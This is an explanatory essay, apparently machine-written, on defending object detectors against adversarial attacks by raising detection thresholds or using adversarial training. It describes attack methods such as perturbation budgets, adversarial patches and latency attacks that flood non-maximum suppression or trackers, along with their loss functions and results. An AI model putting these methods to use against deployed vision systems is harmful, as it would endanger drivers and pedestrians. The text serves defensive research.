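# Higher detection thresholds and adversarial training as defences for object detectors, and what they do to generalisation

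## How object detectors decide, how they are attacked, and what generalisation means

An object detector is a computer-vision model that outputs boxes around the objects in an image. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots depend on these models. Since 2017, researchers have found many ways to alter an image, or the scene in front of the camera, so that a detector misses real objects or reports objects that are not there.

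Two defences are common. One is to raise the detection threshold, the lowest confidence score at which a box counts as a detection. The other is adversarial training, which means training the detector on attacked images with their correct labels. Each makes some attacks harder. Researchers disagree about the side effects, which may include worse performance in fog, at night, or against attacks left out of the training.

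### From pixels to boxes

A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Given a street photograph from a car's camera, 640 pixels on a side and showing five pedestrians, it lays a fine, a medium and a coarse grid over the picture and predicts one candidate box for every cell. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of the widely used YOLO family whose dense output contains 8,400 candidates. Each candidate has four numbers for the box's position and size plus one score per class, which makes 84 numbers on COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 classes of everyday object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first use a network to propose regions likely to contain something, then classify and refine those regions.

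Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates lie on road, sky and walls and score close to zero, so the threshold removes them. Duplicates remain, because several neighbouring cells have usually produced a box around the same person. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box left until it has processed them all. The boxes it keeps are the detector's final output.

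Some programs apply the threshold before NMS and some after. The final boxes are the same either way, since only a higher-scoring box can delete another. But thresholding first leaves NMS far fewer pairs of boxes to compare, which matters for attacks that aim to slow the system down.

Duplicates arise from the way the dense output is trained. In YOLO26, up to ten candidates count as correct for each real object, so the network learns to give high scores to clusters of boxes. *YOLOv10* (2024) describes a parallel output for which only one candidate per object counts as correct in training, so that the detector can do without NMS. YOLO26 offers both outputs. The default returns at most 300 boxes and doesn't use NMS, while the dense output with NMS is typically slightly more accurate but slower. DETR and the transformer-based detectors that followed it also do without NMS, by pairing each real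 object with exactly one prediction during training. With all of these designs, someone still has to choose a score threshold to decide which boxes count.

### Counting the errors

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5, the usual minimum for counting a detection as correct.

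*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to count a detector's correct and incorrect results. Each real object can match only one box, and if several boxes qualify, the one with the highest score is matched. A matched box is a true positive, an unmatched box is a false positive, or false alarm, and an unmatched object is a miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

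Suppose eight boxes on the street photograph survive NMS with the threshold near zero. Each row of the table below gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the box in that row and every box above it count as detections.

| Score | What the box surrounds | False alarms | Missed pedestrians | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian, close by | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
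| 0.88 | Pedestrian, close by | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.74 | Shop-window mannequin | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.61 | Pedestrian in shade | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.47 | Pedestrian, far off | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | Signpost | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.21 | Pedestrian half behind a van | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | Litter bin | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system reports the mannequin and misses two people. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the mannequin but misses a third pedestrian. Lowering it to 0.2 finds everybody but gives two false alarms. As the threshold goes up, recall can only fall or stay level. Precision usually rises, but not always. In this example, precision and recall are both lower at 0.7 than at 0.45.

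Average precision (AP) summarises such a table in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Here, AP is about 0.86 under the usual smoothing rule. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. COCO's version also averages over ten IoU pass marks, from 0.50 to 0.95, so detectors that place boxes more accurately score higher.

These averages are useful for comparing detectors, but they can hide how a working system performs at its single threshold. AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a change to the detector halved every score in the table, AP would stay at 0.86, but a system with its threshold at 0.5 would report nothing. For the same reason, mAP does not measure calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of detections that are correct.

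Oksuz and colleagues give an example of three detectors with the same AP but very different faults. One finds every object but half of its boxes are false, another raises no false alarms but misses half of the objects, and the third places its boxes badly. AP also doesn't help in choosing a threshold, since any threshold above zero can only lower it. In their tests, the performance of the detector Cascade R-CNN changed little over a range of thresholds, while that of ATSS was much more sensitive to the threshold. The same increase in threshold could therefore harm one detector much more than another.

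*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that whoever deploys a detector has to fix one threshold, even if the benchmark covers a range of them. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) compares detectors on 1,511 apples at a threshold of 0.05. YOLO11n, which placed boxes most precisely, found 1,465 apples and raised 920 false alarms. YOLOv10n found 1,445 and raised 745 false alarms, which gave it the best balance of precision and recall. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) calculates an upper limit on the threshold for each detector it tests, based on the requirement that it find every pedestrian in the foreground. The limit varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, and the detectors' averaged scores were unrelated to the number of false boxes they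 produced at that limit.

### Moving the criterion and improving the separation

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians put into its modern form in the 1950s, deals with yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence. It distinguishes two causes that a simple success rate mixes up, the observer's criterion and the separation between cases with and without an object. Along a line representing the strength of the evidence, cases with an object form one bell curve, and cases with only background form an overlapping curve lower down. The criterion is the point on the line above which the observer answers yes. The separation, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations.

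The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F determine both the separation, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a separation of 2 and the criterion halfway between the peaks, the observer has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. A criterion one standard deviation stricter gives 50% hits and 2% false alarms, and one standard deviation looser gives 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The ability to tell objects from background is the same in all three cases. Only a wider separation improves both rates together. At d′ = 3, with the criterion halfway, hits rise to 93% and false alarms fall to 7%.

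Raising a detection threshold moves only the criterion and leaves the network, the scores and the order of the boxes unchanged. Training changes the scores, so it may widen or narrow the separation. It may also shift all the scores up or down together, which at a fixed threshold looks exactly like a change of criterion.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, whereas lost sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms. Their paper is about people whose detection rate drops as they watch for rare targets over long periods. False alarms can't distinguish the two causes if they were near zero to begin with, because they then have no room to fall. A detector at a very high threshold is in that position, so we can infer little about the cause of a loss of recall there.

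The same confusion arises in machine vision. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies the theory to a model that classifies damaged buildings as "Red" or not. When a benchmark contains many Red buildings, a looser criterion can raise recall and overall accuracy even if the model discriminates no better than before, or worse.

The theory needs some adjustment for object detectors. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires counting the times the detector correctly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of places where an object might have been. Researchers therefore report precision, or false alarms per image, and judge separation from the whole precision-recall curve. The distinction between separation and threshold still applies, although d′ is seldom available.

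### Attacks and attackers

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker instead adjusts the image to raise the loss, without changing the weights. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) write this as a search for the change δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, θ, y), where x is the image, θ the weights and y the correct answer. Usually, no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which people rarely notice.

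A detector's loss typically adds up separate terms for the class, the position of the box and "objectness", meaning whether the box contains an object. An attacker can target whichever term suits the attack. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, explain that a hiding attack (which they call "vanishing") can work by lowering the objectness of candidate boxes, and a fabrication attack by raising it. Hiding succeeds once a real object's score drops below the detection threshold, and fabrication succeeds once a false box's score rises above it.

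Mislabelling attacks change the predicted class but leave the box in place. ShapeShifter, for example, alters stop signs so that detectors take them for something else. Other attacks shift the box off its object. Others exploit NMS. Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS deletes nothing and the output fills with dense false positives. PhantomSponges is a latency attack that creates so many boxes for nonexistent objects that NMS takes much longer to run. Nguyen and colleagues class this as an attack on availability rather than on the integrity of the predictions. Detectors without NMS lack the step that PhantomSponges overloads.

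Attacks come in two main forms. One makes small changes across the whole image that are meant to be invisible. The other is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern that the attacker can print on a sign or a T-shirt. A patch has to keep working as the angle and the light change, so attackers optimise it over many randomly rotated and brightened copies.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches of this kind only digitally, by pasting them onto pictures of people. They used the conventional thresholds of 0.5 for closed-set detectors, which have a fixed list of classes, and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, which take the name of the class as text. A patch can also cause a miss by covering part of the person, so they counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch. Adversarial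 patches made the closed-set detector YOLO11s fail on 78.3% of those images, including 72.8% in which it produced no box. The open-vocabulary detector GDINO-Base failed on 54.9%. It produced no box in 29.9% of the images, drew the box around the patch in 10.7% and put it somewhere else in 14.3%.

Liang and colleagues consider the misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones, because a downstream system can detect that a box is missing but not that it is wrong. This is true when the system already knows that a person is present, as in their single-person pictures. On a road, the system can't tell that a box is missing, because the detector also outputs no box when the street is empty. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) take the opposite view for cars in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, arguing that a miss leaves no trace while the system is running.

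The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights and can compute directly which pixels to change. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the results, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. A grey-box attacker has part of the information. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence. If an operator has raised the threshold to 0.8, for example, an adaptive attacker designs the attack for that threshold. A white-box attacker is not necessarily adaptive and may still run a stock attack that was not designed for the defence. Stock attacks are therefore an easier test of a defence than adaptive attacks, which are the test that matters.

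### Three senses of generalisation

A detector generalises if it works on inputs that were not in its training data. Generalisation covers several abilities, and much of the argument over the two defences comes from confusing them.

In the narrowest sense, generalisation means detecting objects in new images of the same kind as the training images. Researchers measure this by testing on part of a dataset that they set aside before training. In the study by Liang and colleagues, YOLO11s detected between 92% and 100% of the people in ordinary held-out pictures, depending on the dataset.

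Unseen natural conditions are harder. They include weather, darkness, poor image quality, new places and unfamiliar-looking objects. On street views from Waymo's self-driving cars, the same YOLO11s found 74.5% of the people. Taylor and colleagues measured how a change in conditions affects a threshold. They left a detector's weights unchanged and used clear daytime images to choose a threshold meant to keep misses to 20%. At night the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects. New thresholds for the night images brought misses back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With so many false alarms, the problem at night is probably that the detector separates objects from background poorly, which no threshold can fix.

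Generalisation can also mean withstanding attacks not seen in training. A detector trained on faint changes to the whole image may face a patch, and one trained on hiding attacks may face fabrication. The attack budget may be larger, or the attacker may adapt. A detector that generalises in one sense may not generalise in another, and the different senses can interact. When Liang and colleagues moved their patches from ordinary pictures to Waymo's street views, the failure rate of YOLO11s under attack rose from 78.3% to 86.1%, while that of YOLO26s fell from 65.3% to 38.7%. They had not optimised the patches for street views, so part of the fall may reflect a patch that generalised badly rather than a more robust detector.

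Supporters of a higher threshold argue that it forces an attacker to build up stronger false evidence for every invented object. Supporters of adversarial training argue that it makes the network rely on features that small changes cannot disturb. Critics reply that both defences narrow the range of things a detector will recognise. A real person in fog or half behind a van tends to get a low score, so a threshold that removes fabricated boxes also removes that person, and a hiding attack doesn't have to lower scores as far. Critics also argue that adversarial training fits the detector to the attacks in its training set and reduces accuracy elsewhere. Others answer that this loss comes from particular training methods and that better ones avoid it. The disagreement about thresholds is therefore over how many real objects are missed when the threshold rises, while the disagreement about adversarial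 training is over whether it improves the separation between objects and background in general or only for objects and attacks that resemble the training data.

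## The case for a higher detection threshold

An operator can raise the detection threshold by changing one number in a settings file, and can reverse the change at once. This requires no retraining, attacked images or access to the training data. To fabricate a box, an attacker has to alter the image enough to push the detector's confidence score for some stretch of road or sky above the threshold, so a higher threshold requires a larger alteration.

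This helps only against fabrication attacks, including latency attacks, and it makes hiding attacks easier.

### The background margin

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, give the idea a definition. The background margin (their full term is "background boundary margin") is the smallest image change that lifts the score of a background region to the threshold:

margin = min ‖δ‖ such that s(x + δ) = t

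Here x is the image, δ is the change to it, s is the score of a candidate box over the region, and t is the threshold. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so that the margin can be compared with a perturbation budget.

Wang and colleagues found that an attacker can produce phantoms, which are boxes around objects that do not exist, with smaller changes to the background than to regions that already contain an object. On driving images, phantoms appeared beside and above the road before they appeared on the cars.

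Nobody can easily compute the exact margin of a deep network, but a linear estimate shows how it depends on the threshold. A detector usually produces a score by passing a raw number z, called the logit, through the function s = 1/(1 + e^−z). Going the other way, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 0.5 has a logit of 0. For a small change to the image,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ, the gradient at pixel i, is the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel gets brighter. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full ε in whichever direction raises the logit. The total rise is then ε Σ|gᵢ|. Setting the new logit equal to the threshold's logit and solving for ε gives

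ε ≈ (logit(t) − z) / Σ|gᵢ|

Suppose a background box has a logit of −3, which is a score of about 0.05, and each 1/255 of change to every pixel can raise the logit by 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a logit of −1.1, which is 1.9 higher, so an attacker needs a perturbation of about 3.8/255 to reach it. The attacker needs 6/255 to reach a threshold of 0.5 and about 7.7/255 to reach 0.7, about twice the perturbation needed for 0.25.

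The table gives the same calculation for other starting scores, with the gradients unchanged. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Score before the attack | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.001 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |

Raising the detection threshold from 0.25 to 0.7 adds 3.9/255 to the perturbation an attacker needs in every row. The proportional increase is largest for things that already look a little like an object, such as a litter bin that scores 0.2 as a pedestrian. At a threshold of 0.25, an attacker needs very little perturbation to make the detector report the bin as a pedestrian. For blank sky, which scores 0.001, the same change increases the required perturbation by only a third.

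The estimate assumes that the gradients stay constant all the way to the threshold. In a real network they change, so an attack that takes many small steps and recalculates the gradients at each one may need a smaller perturbation. The estimate also covers only one box. A latency attack has to raise the scores of thousands of boxes above the threshold with one perturbation, so its budget must be at least the largest of their separate margins, and usually more, because a pixel change that raises one box's score may lower its neighbour's. The threshold affects only the numerator of the estimate, and changing the gradients in the denominator takes training.

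### How the threshold enters a latency attack

Phantom Sponges shows the threshold at work inside an attack. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, optimised a single perturbation on 1,500 images, so that an attacker could add it unchanged to every frame of a video. The target, YOLOv5, multiplies an objectness score by a class score and discards every candidate whose product does not exceed the threshold, T_conf. Only the rest go on to NMS. For each discarded candidate, the attack's main loss term is

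ℓ = T_conf − (objectness × class score)

The attack adds up how far each discarded box's score falls below the detection threshold and divides by the total number of candidates. Reducing this loss raises the scores of the discarded boxes. Shapira and colleagues designed the term so that a box drops out of the sum once it passes the threshold, which concentrates the optimisation on boxes that are still below it. Another term shrinks the boxes so that NMS deletes fewer of them, and a third preserves the detections of real objects so that the attack is harder to notice.

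Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 after the attacker has fixed the perturbation should therefore remove every phantom that only just passed the old threshold. An attacker who knows the new threshold can optimise a new perturbation with 0.5 in the loss, but must then raise the score of each discarded box further within the same perturbation budget. Multiplying the two factors that make up the score adds to the difficulty. If the factors are equal, each must reach 0.5 to give a score of 0.25, but 0.84 to give 0.7.

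Shapira and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.25, so they did not measure this effect. They did vary the budget, and larger budgets pushed more candidates above the threshold. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) repeated the original attack on the small version of YOLOv5. Both teams limited the total change to the whole image, so their budgets cannot be compared directly with the per-pixel figures above. In one configuration, raising the budget from 30 to 70 increased the candidates entering NMS from 5,201 to 11,972. NMS took 1.9 milliseconds at the lower budget and 7.5 at the higher one, compared with 0.8 on clean images.

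The time grew faster than the number of boxes because NMS compares boxes in pairs. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that NMS time is roughly constant for small numbers of candidates, then grows with the square of the number. Halving a large number of candidates should therefore cut NMS time to about a quarter. This is an advantage of the threshold as a defence against latency attacks, because it removes candidates before NMS, the slow step.

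Their own attack, Overload, uses the threshold differently. It raises the product of a candidate's objectness and class score until the candidate passes the threshold, then keeps raising the objectness. Its phantoms will therefore probably survive a later increase in the threshold better than those of Phantom Sponges. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, Overload increased the median processing time of YOLOv5s from 16 to 218 milliseconds. For the median attacked image, 24,000 of a possible 25,200 candidates reached NMS.

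### Detectors without NMS

YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR (a fast relative of DETR) can run without NMS, in which case their running time doesn't depend on how many boxes they report. In a car, however, the boxes usually go to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame so that each vehicle or pedestrian keeps one identity. The tracker compares every new box with every object it is already following, so false boxes slow it down. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks this stage.

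The attack tries to maximise the number of boxes scoring above the threshold τ, but a plain count gives the optimiser no gradient. Gu and colleagues replace the count with a sum of smooth weights, one per box, w = σ(50(c − τ)), where c is the box's score and σ is the S-shaped function that also turns logits into scores. With τ at 0.25, scores of 0.05, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.90 have weights of 0.00, 0.38, 0.62 and 1.00. Almost all the gain comes from raising scores across a narrow band around the threshold, since raising one from 0.35 to 0.90 adds less than 0.01 to its weight. For RT-DETR, which resisted this objective, they instead push every score towards a target 0.3 above the threshold. At τ = 0.25 the target is 0.55, so a phantom box that reaches it would still be detected if the threshold were raised to 0.5, but not if it were raised to 0.6.

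Gu and colleagues conclude that the overload depends on the strength of the attack, how crowded the scene is, and the detection threshold. They measured the effects of the first two. The role of the threshold follows from the design of the attack, but they ran their main tests at 0.25 and did not try raising it as a defence. With one perturbation for all frames, YOLOv10 and a common tracker called ByteTrack took 2% longer than normal at an attack strength of 4/255, 47% longer at 8/255 and 2.6 times as long at 16/255, and still met a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. At 32/255 they took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline on 62% of frames.

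In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked a tracker that receives its boxes from YOLOv5, and they varied the detection threshold. The attack increased the number of tracked objects by about 92 times the normal number at a threshold of 0.2, and by 68 times at 0.4. Doubling the threshold therefore reduced the effect by only about a quarter. Ma and colleagues conclude that better thresholds cannot fully defend against the attack, and add that tuning them usually makes performance on ordinary images much worse.

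I would be wrong to read the quarter as exact in either direction.

The normal number of tracked objects probably fell at the higher threshold too. If so, the number of phantoms fell by more than the ratio did. However, Ma and colleagues do not state whether they optimised the attack separately for each threshold, and an attack optimised for a threshold of 0.4 might have lost less of its effect.

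### Realistic settings and caps on boxes

How much this matters depends on whether latency attacks work outside their designers' test conditions. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, built a framework called EVADE to test this, and concluded that the attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the work in detail in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. EVADE covered Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and its enhanced version by Schoof and colleagues, on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. Perturbations meant to work on any image failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another.

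Monteuuis and colleagues reached their conclusion about speed by timing NMS on artificial sets of boxes and comparing the results with time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed the limits. On an ordinary processor, NMS could take up to two seconds with YOLOv5, which can pass it 25,000 candidate boxes, but less than half a second with YOLOv8, which can pass only 8,000.

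These limits are generous. A system that processes 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the 218 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson NX would exceed even a 100-millisecond limit. The results on transfer are harder to dismiss, since they mean that the attacker has to know the exact model. They also affect the case for a higher threshold, because an attack that barely works is easier to stop with a modest increase, but there is less to gain from stopping it.

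In their survey, Gu and colleagues criticise the original evaluations for omitting decisive settings, including the confidence threshold. This criticism is too broad, because Shapira and colleagues report a threshold of 0.25. But it is fair to the extent that a reported slowdown applies only to the combination of attack, model and settings tested.

EVADE's most striking defence was a cap on the number of output boxes. The widely used Ultralytics software discards boxes below the threshold, sorts the rest, keeps up to 30,000 and runs NMS on all of them. It then cuts the output to a maximum, normally 300. Lowering this maximum to 10 reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, close to the 5 that ordinary images gave. As the survey points out, this does not show that NMS did any less work, because the cap applies only after NMS has finished and keeps the count at 10 or below regardless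 of how many boxes NMS processed.

Chen and colleagues varied the overlap at which NMS deletes a box, from the strictest setting to one that deletes nothing. For the median attacked image, the output rose from 550 boxes to 24,381, but the processing time rose only from 200 to 245 milliseconds. The number of boxes NMS keeps is therefore a poor measure of how much work it does, and a defence has to limit the boxes going in to reduce that work. The models produce fewer than 30,000 candidates, so the 30,000 limit never takes effect, and in practice the detection threshold determines how many boxes NMS has to process.

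An output cap only partly protects the stages that follow. A tracker typically keeps a lost object for 30 frames, so even with at most 300 boxes per frame it could accumulate about 9,000 false objects. *SlowPerception* (2024) considers a limit on the tracker's own list, which could be effective but is hard to set. A cap before NMS is also hard to set. Wang and colleagues, in their work on the background margin, note that a high cap lets phantom objects through, while a low one rejects real objects in crowds and heavy traffic.

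In the TrackFlood experiments with RT-DETR, a cap of 10 boxes per frame between detector and tracker cut the slowdown from 8% to 1%, but let through only 42% of the boxes that the detector reports on unattacked images. A cap of 20 let through 70% and left a slowdown of 6%. A cap guarantees a maximum number of boxes per frame under any attack, which a threshold cannot do, but a threshold keeps confident detections even when the street is busy.

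### Attackers who aim for high scores

The main objection to a higher threshold is that an adaptive attacker will optimise for high confidence. The attacker can replace 0.25 with 0.7 in the loss of Phantom Sponges or TrackFlood, or use a loss that ignores the threshold. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss that ignores it. For every box in the classes under attack, the loss includes (score − 1)², which keeps falling until the score reaches 1. A second term shrinks the boxes.

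On YOLOv3, even the weakest version of the attack made at least 90% of the output boxes false, and stronger versions made up to 99.9% false. In all but the weakest versions, mAP fell to zero. These results held as the team varied the NMS overlap threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. However, the team kept the separate objectness threshold, which sets how confident a box must be to count, at 0.5 throughout. Daedalus therefore defeats an objectness threshold of 0.5, but its tests do not measure what would happen at 0.7 or 0.9.

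They also varied the attack's "confidence", γ, from 0.1 to 0.9. This is the fraction by which the attack must reduce its starting loss to count as successful, not a detection score. If scores start near zero and we ignore the loss term for box size, a 70% reduction could mean that 70% of the boxes score 1 and the rest 0, or that every box scores about 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would admit most boxes in the first case and none in the second. So γ cannot stand in for a detection threshold, although a higher γ generally requires higher scores.

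Subject to this caution, the results show how much harder the attack becomes as γ rises. It succeeded on all ten test images up to γ = 0.6, on 70% of them at 0.7 and on 40% at 0.8 and 0.9. The average distortion of the image, on the paper's own scale, was 345 at γ = 0.5, 1,670 at 0.6 and 14,391 at 0.9. Flooding the output with high-scoring detections is therefore possible, but it requires much larger changes to the image.

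Adversarial patches strengthen the objection. A patch covers a limited area but can change the pixels inside it by any amount, so a per-pixel budget no longer limits the attacker. When Ma and colleagues turned their attack into a digital patch, it created slightly more false tracks than the faint version, which they attribute to the patch's ability to produce confident boxes in chosen places.

Defenders of a higher threshold can accept all this and still argue that the extra effort matters when the attacker is limited by the need to stay invisible, the size of a sticker or the time available to optimise. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 gets the box past a threshold of 0.25 but not past 0.5. With 8/255, the attacker can raise the score to about 0.73 at most, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.75. A higher threshold can also help against a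 latency attack without stopping every phantom, because the attack needs many boxes and each one that falls below the threshold reduces the work for NMS or the tracker.

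## The case for adversarial training

Unlike a higher threshold, adversarial training changes the detector's scores, and it can help against hiding attacks as well as fabrication attacks. An attack program alters each training image to make the detector fail, and the training program then adjusts the detector's weights so that it gives the right answer on the altered image.

### The min-max objective

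Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that search:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

As before, x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the weights, δ the attacker's change and ε the budget. E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds, for each image, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part finds the weights for which this worst-case loss is lowest on average.

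The formula is appealing because it defines the goal by what the attacker may do to the image, rather than by a list of known attacks. If the loss stays low for every change within the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But nobody can find the exact worst change to a deep network's input, so training uses the worst change a search finds, and the quality of that search limits the protection.

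Mądry and colleagues studied this problem on image classifiers, not detectors. They searched for harmful changes from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found many different ones, but all raised the loss by nearly the same amount. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find anything much worse. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR10, a standard benchmark.

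### One training step

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program computes how the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter, then moves every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved further than ε from its original value, the program brings it back to the limit. This is the "projection". It also keeps every pixel within the valid range of brightness. The program repeats this several times:

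δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to the image), −ε, ε)

Next comes the outer step, an ordinary weight update computed on the attacked image, with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L with respect to the weights, at x + δ)

Adversarial training updates the weights using the attacked image because that image gives the worst-case loss at the current weights, which is the loss training aims to lower. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst perturbation δ slightly, but this shift hardly affects the loss because δ already maximises it.

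A toy detector with two pixels shows both steps. Its logit is z = 2(p − 0.5) + 12(q − 0.5), where p and q are the pixels' brightnesses, between 0 and 1. An object has p = 0.80 and q = 0.55, and a piece of background has p = 0.20 and q = 0.45. The two differ much more in p than in q, but the network gives q six times the weight. On clean images the object scores 0.77 and the background 0.23.

Suppose the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.06. To hide the object, the attacker must lower its logit, which means darkening both pixels because both weights are positive. The first step takes them to 0.74 and 0.49. The second would take them to 0.68 and 0.43, which is 0.12 below their original values, so the projection returns them to 0.70 and 0.45. The logit is now 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which gives a score of 0.45. The same attack in reverse brightens the background's pixels to 0.30 and 0.55 and raises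 its score to 0.55. The attacked background scores higher than the attacked object, so any threshold low enough to detect the object also produces a false detection on the background.

With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each weight is (score − target) × (pixel − 0.5), where the target is 1 for an object and 0 for background. For the attacked object, the gradient is (0.45 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.11 for p's weight and (0.45 − 1) × (−0.05) = +0.0275 for q's. The attacked background gives the same two gradients. With a learning rate of 10, far larger than usual so that the effect is visible, p's weight rises from 2 to 3.1 and q's falls from 12 to 11.7.

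| Scores | Object, clean | Background, clean | Object, attacked | Background, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| After an adversarial step | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The last two rows show attacks recomputed for the new weights. An ordinary training step on the clean images raises both weights, because q is informative when nobody interferes with it. The adversarial step lowers q's weight, because the attacker can reverse the small difference in q but not the large one in p. After this single step, a threshold of 0.5 again separates the attacked object from the attacked background, but barely.

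The inner search takes most of the computation. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Free adversarial training reduces this by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It updates both at once and uses the same batch of images several times in a row, so that the attack builds up as the weights change.

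### Which loss should the attacker raise?

A classifier makes one prediction per image, but a detector's loss sums separate terms for class, position and often objectness over every object in the image. The attack used in training can raise the whole sum or any part of it. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) therefore write the adversarial training objective for detectors with two separate losses, one that the attacker maximises and another that training minimises. They note that adversarial training still dominates research on defending detectors, and that its results usually depend on the choice of attack, budget and loss.

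Before Zhang and Wang published *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), researchers had published many attacks on detectors but hardly any defences. Zhang and Wang first measured how the losses interact in SSD, an early one-stage detector. An attack on the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and an attack on the localisation loss also caused wrong classes, because both outputs depend on the same underlying network. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often pointed in different directions. For some pixels, a change that made the class less certain also made the box more accurate, so the gradients partly cancelled in an attack on the sum of the losses.

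Zhang and Wang therefore make two versions of each training image, one that attacks classification and another that attacks localisation, each with a single gradient step. Their program computes the total loss on each version and trains on the one with the higher loss. They called this multi-task domain training, or MTD. The table gives their mAP results on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, at an attack budget of 8/255. Other researchers had published the DAG and RAP attacks, which Zhang and Wang did not use in training.

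| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

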